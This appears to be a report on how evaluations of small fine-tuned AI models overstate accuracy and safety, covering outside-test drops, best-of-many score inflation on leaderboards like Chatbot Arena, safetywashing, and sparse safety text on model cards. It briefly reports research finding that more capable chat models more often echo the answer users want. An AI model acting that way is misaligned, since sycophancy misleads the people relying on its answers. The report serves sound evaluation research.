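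Most of the spam isn't fraud, either. *Detection and Prevention of Smishing Attacks* (2025) identified about 290 phishing texts by sorting the collection's 747 spam messages by hand. Scam Sentinel's builder also labelled the test messages by hand, which may have dealt with this problem, but labelling can't add kinds of fraud that the collection lacks. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review, cites a security company's finding that fake job offers made up about 61% of malicious texts in late 2023, but none of Scam Sentinel's eight training categories is for job scams.

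### Testing at home and testing elsewhere

Other spam detectors have lost accuracy on new messages. For *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), Salman, Islam and colleagues downloaded 33 detectors from Hugging Face, got 11 to run, and tested each on 5,000 spam and 5,000 harmless messages. The best missed 9% of the spam and the worst missed 73%, but eight of the 11 flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless messages. If Scam Sentinel follows the same pattern, its false positive rate may well stay low on new messages while its recall drops.

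The drop in accuracy can be fairly small. One of the 11 models, *distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sms-spam-detection*, has an accuracy of 99.2% on its own card. In the outside test it scored 94.2% and caught 89% of the spam. Some of the test material was familiar, because the messages that Salman and colleagues drew on include the UCI collection. They also counted ordinary advertising as spam, so some of the messages the model missed may not have been scams.

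Some builders run the outside test themselves. flowxai warns of a "home-field advantage" in the model card for *scam-guard-qwen06b*, its small scam detector for English and Romanian. The detector beat Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model, on 120 messages from the same generator as its training data. On 20 messages that flowxai wrote separately, it got 18 right and Claude got 19. The one scam it missed was a plea for money from a supposed relative, a type on which it had scored perfectly in the first test. Twenty messages are far too few to rank the two models, since the confidence interval for 18 out of 20 runs from 70% to 97%, but they exposed a weakness that did not show up in the larger test.

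MedVision Edge, another Gemma 4 entry, had a larger outside test. The model checks chest X-rays for five conditions. Its builder trained it on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on 1,103 other NIH images and on 500 from CheXpert, a Stanford collection that five radiologists had labelled. The *medvision-edge-v4-merged* card reports the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

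| Condition | NIH images (home) | CheXpert images (outside) |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.832 | 0.723 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.753 | 0.668 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.703 | 0.797 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter) | 0.627 | 0.667 |
| Pneumonia | 0.617 | 0.501 |

Three scores fell and two rose. An outside test can differ from the original in more than one way, including how accurate its labels are. The builder estimates that 15–20% of the NIH labels are wrong, because software extracted them from written reports, so the model's scores on the NIH data may have understated its performance.

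On the outside images, the model flagged 7 of the 11 people with pneumonia (64%) and 63% of the people without it, which is no better than guessing. With only 11 cases, a rough interval for the score runs from 0.35 to 0.65, so the test doesn't show that the model got worse. It also provides no evidence that the model can detect pneumonia in new images. The builder calls pneumonia detection weak and notes that 11 cases are too few.

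Two of the card's other claims are less careful. It says false alarms for pneumonia lead to "unnecessary referrals rather than missed diagnoses", but the model missed 36% of pneumonia cases in both tests. It also describes AUC as independent of any threshold, the cut-off for counting a result as positive. But each of the ten scores in the table equals, within rounding, the average of the share of sick people flagged and the share of healthy people cleared. AUC equals that average when a model gives only yes-or-no answers, so each score describes a single cut-off. A clinic that wanted fewer false alarms couldn't use these scores to work out how many more cases it would miss with a stricter cut-off.

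The *MedVision Edge* demo page has the heading "Validated on two independent benchmarks", but one of them, the NIH images, is the held-out part of the training collection. The card also calls a 70% improvement in detecting enlarged hearts "validated on independent test sets". That improvement, from 0.490 to 0.832, was measured on the NIH images. For CheXpert, the outside test, the card gives the fine-tuned model's score of 0.723 but no score for the base model, so that test can't confirm any improvement.

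### When a test finds no failures

Bastion runs on the phone, where it monitors calls and can hang up, rather than just show a warning, when it classifies a call as a clear scam. Its team tested it on 100 scripted conversations, half of them scams. It gave the call-ending label to 43 of the 50 scams, a recall of 86% with a confidence interval of 74% to 93%.

The team reports one false positive among the 50 harmless calls, a genuine call from a bank, and says it got a milder label that would only have shown a banner. (The reported precision of 0.977 is 43 out of 44, which suggests that the bank call may have got the stronger label.) If the team's account is right, Bastion would have cut off none of the harmless calls.

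If an app's true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is a reasonable upper limit for the true rate after a test with no failures. For Bastion, with no failures in 50 tests, the limit is 6%. At that rate, someone who gets five genuine calls a day would lose about two a week, yet a test of 50 calls would still show no failures about 1 time in 20. To show that the app cuts off fewer than 1 genuine call in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 harmless calls without a failure. If the bank call did get the stronger label, Bastion had 1 failure in 50, and the upper limit is about 10%.

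The calculation also assumes that the test calls resemble real ones. Bastion's training scripts came from the same collection as the test calls, and the team notes that it hasn't tested the model against scammers who reword their scripts to avoid detection. In use, the model judges a call in 15-second windows, so a ten-minute conversation gives it 40 chances to make a mistake. The app combines verdicts across windows to guard against this, but the card doesn't report an error rate for whole calls in the finished app.

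By the same rule, the builder of Scam Sentinel would have to run its first stage on about 300 dangerous messages without a miss to support a claim of 99% recall. The existing test set has 125, so even a perfect score on it would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 2.4%.

Bastion's team tested compressed copies of its model and found that the most heavily compressed ones lost much or all of the benefit of fine-tuning, with F1 falling from 0.915 to between 0 and 0.73. Scam Sentinel's Ollama page offers a copy compressed by a different method from the one on Hugging Face, yet all four of its scores match those on the Hugging Face card to the first decimal place. It seems more likely that the builder copied the scores from that card than that they retested the model and got the same counts.

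### Taking the image away

A large test can also measure the wrong thing. For *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues asked models questions about microscope images of tissue, with and without the images. Averaged over five standard tests, Gemini 3 Pro got 76.0% right with the images and 53.5% without, where random guessing would get 32.2%. Models could often answer correctly from the wording of the questions and answer options, together with general medical knowledge, although the images raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 22.5 points.

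Fine-tuning can make this problem worse. On one of the tests, a pathology fine-tune called Patho-R1 beat its base model by 11.5 points with the images and by 17.3 points without them. So it had become better at answering pathology questions, but its answers depended less on the images. SlideChat, a model that answers questions about whole tissue slides, is a more extreme case. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* that it got 74.82% right with the slide and 74.41% without it.

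PathOS, the hackathon winner that answers yes-or-no questions about tissue slides, may also be answering without using the images. An accuracy figure for it would mean little without its accuracy on the same questions with blank images. MedVision Edge scored 0.723 for enlarged hearts on the Stanford images. If its builder asked the same question about every X-ray, a model that ignored the images would score about 0.5, so this result is decent evidence that MedVision Edge uses them.

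## How choosing the best score inflates it

The confidence intervals for Scam Sentinel and Bastion assume that the builder tested one finished model once, but builders seldom work that way. Fine-tuning produces checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and a builder can try each one with several prompts and publish the highest score. That score will usually be too high, even if every test was fair.

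### Twenty-seven equally good versions

Suppose a builder has 27 versions of a model, all of which would get 70% of questions right in the long run, and tests each one on 500 questions. The standard error, the typical gap between a measured score and the true one, is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 points. Most versions will score between 68% and 72%, but a few will score higher by luck. The highest of 27 independent scores is on average about 2 standard errors above the true value, or about 74%. A builder who publishes that score will overstate the model's accuracy by about 4 points.

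The inflation grows with the number of versions and shrinks with the size of the test. For versions that are all 70% accurate, the average inflation in percentage points is roughly:

| Versions tested | 100 questions | 500 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 27 | 9 | 4 | 0.9 |

Small builders tend to be in the left-hand column, and five checkpoints with four prompts already make 20 versions.

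These figures assume the versions' errors are independent, which overstates the inflation. A builder normally gives every version the same questions, and checkpoints from one training run tend to get the same ones wrong, so their scores rise and fall together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would cut the 4 points to 2.

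Versions usually differ in quality too, and then some of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the part that isn't. On fresh test questions, the average overstatement is

(1 − *h*²) × *σ* × *κ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured scores, *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and *κ* depends on the number of versions (about 2 for 27). Suppose real differences and random error each have a standard deviation of 2 points. Then *h*² is 0.5 and *σ* is about 2.8, so the best version looks nearly 6 points better than the average one but is really only about 3 points better.

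A builder who tries one change at a time and keeps whatever raises the score has the same problem. Suppose a change makes the model 2 points worse, and the test has a random error of 2 points. The test will still show an improvement about one time in six. By the same paper's calculation, the error in those cases averages about 3 points, so the builder sees a gain of about 1 point.

Public rankings have this bias as well. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that luck inflated one leading score by 0.9 points and puts the corrected score at 78.3%. The correction is small, but the gap between first and second place is often small too.

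### A win on one test out of three

A builder can also choose among benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. If a fine-tune is exactly as good as a rival, it has about an even chance of beating the rival on any one test. Over three independent tests, the chance of at least one win is 88%, and over five it is 97%. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) lists 195 benchmarks for safety alone.

MadriMed-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about medical images, was announced on Hugging Face's forum with one win and two losses. The headline of *Fine-tune our first 2B medical VLM on a single MacBook M4* mentions only the win, over a Google model with twice as many weights. The post itself gives all three results:

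| Test | MadriMed-VL-2B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | 21.05 | 18.8 |
| SLAKE | 65.7 | 72.3 |
| VQA-RAD | 43.09 | 49.9 |

The win means very little. Questions in MedXpertQA-MM have five answer options, so random guessing averages 20%. According to a reply in the same thread, MadriMed got 421 of 2,000 questions right, with a confidence interval of 19.3% to 22.8%, which includes 20%. MedGemma's score of 18.8% is slightly below chance, and random guessing would beat it about nine times in ten on a test of this size.

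The reply also describes what looks like a bug in the builder's test script, which looked for the pictures in a field called "image" although the dataset calls that field "images". The script continued without pictures instead of stopping with an error. Its output lists all 2,000 questions as having no pictures, so the image model's headline result apparently came from text alone.

The builder deserves some credit for including the two losses in the post, linking to the test script and inviting discussion of the method, which made it possible for somebody else to find the bug. The announcement also wasn't a contest entry. The bug fits the rival explanation that builders lack time and skill, and the choice of headline looks like ordinary marketing.

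### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Large companies can choose from many more scores than small builders can. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors ask a question, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength *π* and puts the chance that model *i* beats model *j* at *π*ᵢ/(*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ). A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

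Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, they also collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. This method is approximate because models can misidentify their maker. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 to Google, one to the startup Reka and none to academic labs. According to the paper's conference abstract, the company with 27 variants then released one model, which ranked second.

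The ranked model also differed from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the ranked version to appeal to human voters. They then added the downloadable version separately.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they used the company's models to test the effect directly. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

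LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That's correct, but a company that publishes the better of two noisy scores benefits from this noise.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. The operators object that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers picked arbitrarily. They put the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and expect it to disappear as new votes come in. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation combined the gain from picking a variant that is really better, which a leaderboard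 ought to help a company do, with the gain from picking one that was merely lucky.

The operators are probably closer to right about how much luck alone inflates a score. The identical copies had standard errors of about 10 points, so the luckiest of 27 such copies would score about 20 points too high. That error would make a model that wins 50% of votes against an equal opponent appear to win 53%, and it shrinks as votes accumulate. But private testing would still give large companies an advantage even if every score were perfectly accurate. A company that enters the best of 27 variants can outrank a lab that enters only one model, even if the lab's models are better on average. The leaderboard would then rank the entered models correctly but be a poor guide to which developer builds better models.

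Singh and colleagues also found that large companies got more data from the site. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of contests, while Reka's highest share was 3.3%. The site had also stopped showing nearly nine in ten open models, compared with eight in ten proprietary ones, usually without announcing it.

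To estimate what the data is worth, the researchers fine-tuned the same model three times with different amounts of it. They then compared the results with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site:

| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
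| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge did not improve. The operators object that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human voters. They also dispute the figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the data and put it at 40.9%. Most of that disagreement is about definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the researchers' own total to 38.6%.

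The operators say any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that they helped Cohere test nine. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, still allows this and gives the results only to the provider. Arena now marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. New votes should remove the luck from the winning score, but they don't help a developer who could afford only one variant. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further, with a published limit on variants, such as three at a time, and permanent publication of every score.

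### One graphics card, one day and a hidden test

A contest can avoid much of this inflation by ranking entries on tests the teams have never seen. The NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge did this with small teams. Each team had 24 hours on a single graphics card to fine-tune an approved base model, and renting the card for a typical leading entry cost roughly $7 to $20. The organisers published one set of tests at the start and kept another set, which counted for two-thirds of the final score, secret until entries closed.

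*NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that 182 teams registered. The top teams all chose base models that ranked highly on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Teams could try a model on some of the public tests through an automatic scoring program, which completed more than 700 trials.

Scores on the public tests barely predicted scores on the hidden ones. The correlation was 0.18 on one track and −0.08 on the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some entries did no better than chance on some hidden tasks, and the winners did not have the highest public scores. Saroufim and colleagues say the teams may have overfitted, tuning their models so closely to the public tests that the gains didn't carry over, or the hidden tests may have measured different skills.

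The evidence for overfitting is weaker than those correlations suggest. The organisers report that only the top ten teams in each track reached the hidden stage. A correlation of 0.18 among ten entries is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.7. Keeping only the leaders also narrows the range of public scores, which tends to lower the correlation even if nobody overfitted.

A team can rank lower on secret tests than on public ones for reasons other than overfitting. *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* (2026) reports that its team came 7th of 33 on the public tests and 11th of 17 on the secret ones, and attributes the drop partly to a few metrics that returned no value.

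The contest also provides good evidence for the rival explanation. More than half of the entries would not build on the organisers' machines, mostly because the teams had not specified which versions of other people's software they needed. About 30% were too slow to finish the tests, and about 10% ran out of memory. The deadline may have made these problems worse, but many of these teams would probably also have struggled to run a careful safety test.

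### When reusing a test does little harm

Scores in Kaggle's scored competitions appear much less inflated. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 of these competitions, each with at least 1,000 entries and one with more than 35,000. Kaggle normally splits the test data at random between its public and final rankings, so if builders were fitting their models to the public scores, those scores should be higher than the final ones. In most contests the two were very close. Even among the top entries, accuracy typically differed by less than 1 percentage point.

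Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had unusually large gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data randomly. The others had very small test sets, such as a visible part with 90 examples or about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test examples. This fits the earlier calculation, in which choosing the best of 27 versions adds only about a point on a test that large. Scam Sentinel's test had 300 messages and Bastion's had 100 calls, so neither builder could safely reuse their test many times.

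The findings from the Kaggle study and the Efficiency Challenge can both be right because they measured different things. Kaggle's final test contains more examples of the same kind as the visible ones, so a gap between the visible and final scores mainly shows the effect of reusing the visible examples. The Efficiency Challenge used different tasks for its hidden tests. Real use of a builder's model is more like those hidden tests, because users' messages and images will differ from the builder's examples.

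Organisers can also limit how much entrants learn from each score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simple rule. For each new entry from a team:

1. Calculate its score without showing it to the team.
2. If it beats the team's best published score by more than a set margin, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, show the old score again.

Under the rule, a team never sees small lucky gains, so it can't accumulate them. Each published improvement also raises the score that the next one must beat.

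Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs no skill. An entrant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50% and combines them by majority vote. Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, so the combination scores well on the public leaderboard, but it is still right only half the time on new examples. With *k* entries and *n* test examples, the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). Under the Ladder rule, the worst-case error grows only with the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, so thousands of extra entries make little difference.

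A practical version of the rule sets the margin from the data. It compares the new entry with the old one on each example, then divides the standard deviation of the differences by the square root of the number of examples. Suppose that on a 500-question test, a new model correctly answers 20 questions the old one got wrong, but misses 15 the old one got right. Its score is 1 percentage point higher, but the margin is about 1.2 points, so the old score stays. If it had gained 25 questions and lost 15, its 2-point improvement would have exceeded the margin of about 1.3. This standard is fairly lenient, because a new model that is only as good as the old one would still pass by luck about one time in six.

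Blum and Hardt tried the rule on 1,785 entries from a Kaggle contest, and it changed only a few places in the top ten. They suggest that some builders follow it without knowing, by ignoring any score that isn't clearly better than their previous best. This may partly explain why Roelofs and colleagues later found so little overfitting. The rule is weaker if one person enters under several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

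### Leaving safety off a leaderboard, or adding it

If a builder chooses among 27 versions by accuracy alone, and accuracy is unrelated to safety, the chosen version will be about as safe as the average one. If the training that raises accuracy also weakens safety, the builder will tend to pick a less safe version. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 chat models and found some sign of such a trade-off. The more capable models tended to be more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated the answer the user seemed to want.

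Adding a safety score to the leaderboard helps only if the score measures safety. Ren and colleagues combined 12 ability tests into one capability score for each model, using the weighting that best captured the differences between models. They then measured how closely the ranking on each safety test followed the ranking by capability. They reversed scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer:

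| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment by age, gender and race | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

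A builder could climb a leaderboard made of tests like ETHICS and TruthfulQA by switching to a more capable base model, then advertise the higher score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing and also accuse large developers of it. Google DeepMind, for instance, had reported a reading comprehension control from a bias test as a safety result.

This criticism applies more to harmlessness claims than to protection claims. A scam filter protects people by recognising scams, so a more capable filter is more protective. But the criticism does affect how to read one hackathon result. MindBridge, the mental health screening tool, halved its Brier score while its accuracy rose by 25 points, and much of the improvement in the score may reflect that gain in accuracy rather than better calibrated confidence. Ren and colleagues found that differences in Brier score between models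 almost entirely follow differences in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96.

The link between capability and safety scores seems to be weaker among newer models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and its measure of misalignment among 21 models, but only 0.07 among 19 models added later. It also found that models of similar capability had very different safety scores, from 0.99 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3. Builders who choose a base model by its capability ranking would miss that difference.

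A good safety score may reflect a company's filters rather than the model itself. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) sends models harmful requests and gives 1 point for a refusal, half a point for a partial or evasive answer and nothing for full compliance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got a perfect 1.00, but only because their companies' filters blocked every request before it reached the model. A model that a small builder downloads has no such filter unless the builder adds one. The test also includes no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get 1.00 too.

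Old safety tests can also overstate a model's safety. When the AIR-BENCH team updated its 2024 prompts, scores fell by 0.06 on average and by 0.20 for DeepSeek V3.2. Models that screen for harmful prompts can lose much more. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one fell from 91% accuracy on public prompts to 34% on 145 new ones. New prompts may be harder, so such a drop doesn't prove that anyone trained on the old ones.

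Choosing the best safety score inflates it in the same way as choosing the best accuracy. Suppose 27 versions of the chemistry tutor each give a dangerous answer to 5% of harmful requests, and the builder tests every version on 100 requests. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will fail at most once. The builder could then publish a failure rate of 1% or less for a model whose true rate is 5%. Retesting the chosen version on requests not used to choose it would give the true rate on average.

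## What model cards leave out about safety

Most builders publish nothing about the safety of their models. Estimates of the share of models with published safety information range from about 2% to 75%, because researchers studied different models and counted different things.

### Templates that nobody filled in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined a snapshot of Hugging Face from October 2022, in which 32,111 of 74,970 models had a model card. A program sorted each card's sections by topic, using keywords in the headings and text. It found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards, on limitations in 17.4% and on evaluation in 15.4%.

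A model card can include a risk section that its builder never filled in. Hugging Face's template has a heading for bias, risks and limitations, and some training software adds the template to new models automatically. Until the builder replaces it, the section contains the words "More Information Needed" and a reminder that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model". A program that searches for words like "risk" and "bias" will therefore find them even if the builder wrote nothing.

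In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) searched 461,181 model cards from July 2024. They found a section on risks, limitations, misuse or a similar topic in 64,116 of them (14%), but in 52,983 of those the builder had left the template unchanged. After also excluding sections that only referred readers to another card, they had 9,668 cards with actual text about risks, or 2.1% of the total. Much of this text was copied, so the 9,668 cards contained only 2,672 different texts.

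*Responsible AI in the OSS*, a 2025 conference paper by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, reports almost the same share using a different method. They ran Hugging Face's card scanner on the 456,545 models on the site that were ready to use in June 2024, then removed the placeholder text. After that, 15.9% of the models still had some form of evaluation in their cards, and 2.2%, again about 10,000 models, had some text on risks. The totals aren't quite comparable, because this one includes models without a card, but the agreement is still good evidence that about 2% of models had text on risks in mid-2024.

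When Rao and colleagues searched the 2022 snapshot, they found a risk section in 17.3% of the cards, close to the earlier count. In 4,179 cards, or 13% of the total, that section had real text. (The paper gives two different totals for the 2022 risk sections, and the higher one would make it 16%.) Over two years, the share of cards with a risk section fell only from 17% to 14%, while the share with real text in that section fell from at least 13% to 2%. The number of cards with real text more than doubled, but the total number of cards grew 14-fold.

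Individuals contributed about 88% of the models Chakraborti and colleagues studied. Most of them presumably never entered a contest, so contests can't be the main reason that risk text is so rare. Hackathon teams that write nothing about risks are doing what nearly everyone else does, which fits the rival explanation that small teams lack time and skill, but also fits a general lack of reward for writing about risks. The 2% figure may also make the problem look worse than it is, because app builders on the site had used only 5.5% of these models, and many of the rest were probably experiments that nobody else was meant to run.

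The same researchers looked more closely at 7,092 models with public training data. Those with a published evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of having risk text, and larger teams were more likely to include it. Both results suggest that skill and staff time help. On a competitive leaderboard, however, higher-scoring models were less likely to have risk text. Medical models were no more likely to have it than other models, which is worrying given how much harm a wrong diagnosis can do.

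### Counting words and grading depth

The highest estimate comes from *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They searched the cards of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 for words from a US government list of AI risks, and found at least one in 376 of them (75.2%). The paper's summary table labels these "safety-specific fields", but many of the words, such as "availability", "environment", "interact" and "synthetic", have ordinary technical uses.

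The two most common categories were information security, with 288 models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, with 256, or about half of all popular models. The second count probably overstates how many cards discussed weapons of mass destruction, because the word list for each category includes "capabilities". A card with the sentence "This version has better coding capabilities" would count towards both. The more useful finding from the 75.2% figure is that about a quarter of the most popular models had none of these words on their cards, in any context.

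In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) graded whether 100 Hugging Face model cards covered each topic in detail, superficially or not at all. About 65% of the cards covered safety evaluation, but rarely in detail. More than 90% included some evaluation metrics, compared with 15.9% of models in the much larger count by Chakraborti and colleagues, so these 100 cards were far better than average.

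Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information and 52 for evaluation. A program that looks for standard headings will therefore miss some safety text, so the 2% estimates may be a little low.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested whether software could extract the information from models' public pages. They ran a program that tries to produce an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's components and properties, on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The program could fill in a safety risk assessment for 9.8% of them and technical limitations for 16.7%. These models were roughly the most downloaded 3% on the site, so it isn't surprising that they did better than the average model.

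### What happens to the card when someone fine-tunes the model

Laufer and colleagues mapped family trees of models and found that a derived model's card was on average about half as long as the card of the model it came from. About 30% of derived models had cards containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The wording appeared on fine-tunes and adapters but not on merged or compressed models, which suggests that training software writes it.

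Training software can record the settings it used, but it can't record how the finished model behaves unless somebody tests it. This probably explains why training is the best-covered topic on model cards. Cards generally neglect harms, and only 2% of those in the 2022 snapshot covered environmental impact, but that share was rising while the share covering limitations was falling. Liang and colleagues found that automatic tools had written about 85% of the environmental sections, using their own estimates of carbon emissions. Software that ran a short safety test after training might add safety results to cards in the same way.

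A shorter card isn't necessarily worse, since a builder can link to the base model's card instead of repeating it. Laufer and colleagues measured the length of cards, not their safety content. Rao and colleagues suspect that many builders copy the base model's risk section, which describes the model before they changed it.

The safety language a builder can copy also depends on the supplier. Chae and colleagues found many safety words on Meta's and Google's model cards but few on those for Qwen, the model family that small builders adapt most often. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the cards don't mention it, so a builder who reads only the card won't learn which uses are forbidden.

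The most direct count for small builders comes from Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They were looking for fine-tunes to test, and in January 2026 they found 1,253 derived from Llama-3.2-1B, one of Meta's smallest language models. They first kept the 521 with cards that contained words about fine-tuning or safety. A language model then read each card and answered four yes-or-no questions about what the builder had documented:

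| Documented on the card | Fine-tunes | Share of the 1,253 found |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | 436 | 35% |
| Task | 422 | 34% |
| Training data | 148 | 12% |
| Anything about safety | 60 | 5% |

The 60 cards are 11.5% of those that passed the keyword filter, but 5% is the better estimate for all fine-tunes of this model because the filter, which looked for words like "safety" and "refusal", probably removed few cards that discussed safety. The model that read the cards was fairly small and may have misjudged some of them. Results for five other base models ranged from 2% for a small DeepSeek model to 11% for a small Gemma model.

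### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Models or cards | What counted | Share | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, 2022 | A limitations section, found by keywords | 17.4% | How many cards had such a section, whatever was in it |
| Rao and colleagues | 461,181 cards, 2024 | A risk section with text other than the template | 2.1% | How many builders or their tools supplied any risk text |
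| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models, 2024 | A filled risk section, after removal of placeholders | 2.2% | How rare risk text was across usable models, including those without a card |
| Han and Takahashi | 1,253 fine-tunes of one small model, 2026 | A language model's "yes" on safety | 4.8% | Roughly how often builders who adapted this model wrote about safety |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | A risk field that software could fill | 9.8% | How much safety information a program could extract |
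| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 varied cards | Safety evaluation, at any depth | About 65% | That even well-documented models rarely have detailed safety results |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models, 2026 | At least one word from a broad list | 75.2% | That about a quarter lacked even the vocabulary |

The figures conflict less than they seem to. The share is higher when a study covers only popular models, or when it counts words or headings instead of looking at what the builder wrote. For an ordinary small release, the best estimates are between 2% and 5%. These estimates are less informative about the model behind a typical download, because downloads are concentrated on a few popular models. Even for popular models, nobody has shown that most cards report the result of a safety test.

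### Warnings that nobody can check

Much of the safety text in model cards consists of general disclaimers. Chae and colleagues call such warnings "non-operational" and give the example "may generate harmful content", which no experiment could prove wrong. They propose a template for builders to report observed behaviour instead.

A testable warning for the invented chemistry tutor might read: "We made 200 requests for dangerous instructions in English. The model answered 14. We did not try role-play or other languages." A reader could repeat that test and get a different number, and would know that a request disguised as a story might still work. This warning is only two sentences longer than the stock one, but someone has to run the test before writing it.

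Stock disclaimers are especially common on popular cards. In the 2022 snapshot, they appeared in about 12% of all limitations sections but in 89% of those belonging to the 100 most downloaded models with cards. Popular cards therefore look more complete partly because of legal and practical caution. These disclaimers can still be useful. A clinic that reads "This is not a clinical diagnostic tool" knows not to rely on the model, even without an error rate. The popular cards also discussed specific limits of the model or its data more often, in just over half of their limitations sections.

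The cards also cover some risks much more than others. Rao and colleagues sorted 37,401 mentions of risk from the cards and compared them with 869 incidents in a public database of AI harms. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of the mentions, and technical failures 37%. Malicious use made up only 4% of the mentions but 22% of the incidents, and most of those malicious incidents involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The database relies on news reports, which probably over-represent dramatic cases like deepfake fraud. But the gap is large, and it makes sense that builders write about the errors they see during testing and overlook what a stranger might do with the model.

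### Does better documentation bring more downloads?

If safety documentation attracted downloads, builders would have a reason to write about safety even when no judge awarded points for it. Two studies seem to disagree about whether documentation and downloads are linked. Liang and colleagues found limitations sections on 39% of the 100 most downloaded cards, against 17.4% overall, and evaluation sections on 47%, against 15.4%. Chae and colleagues found no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety words on its card, with downloads explaining less than 1% of the variation.

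Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different ranges of models studied. The 2022 study compared popular models with everything else that had a card. The 2026 study covered only the top 500 of more than 2.6 million models on the site, so a real difference between popular and obscure models could easily fail to show up. A count that includes "capabilities" is also noisy, which makes any link harder to see.

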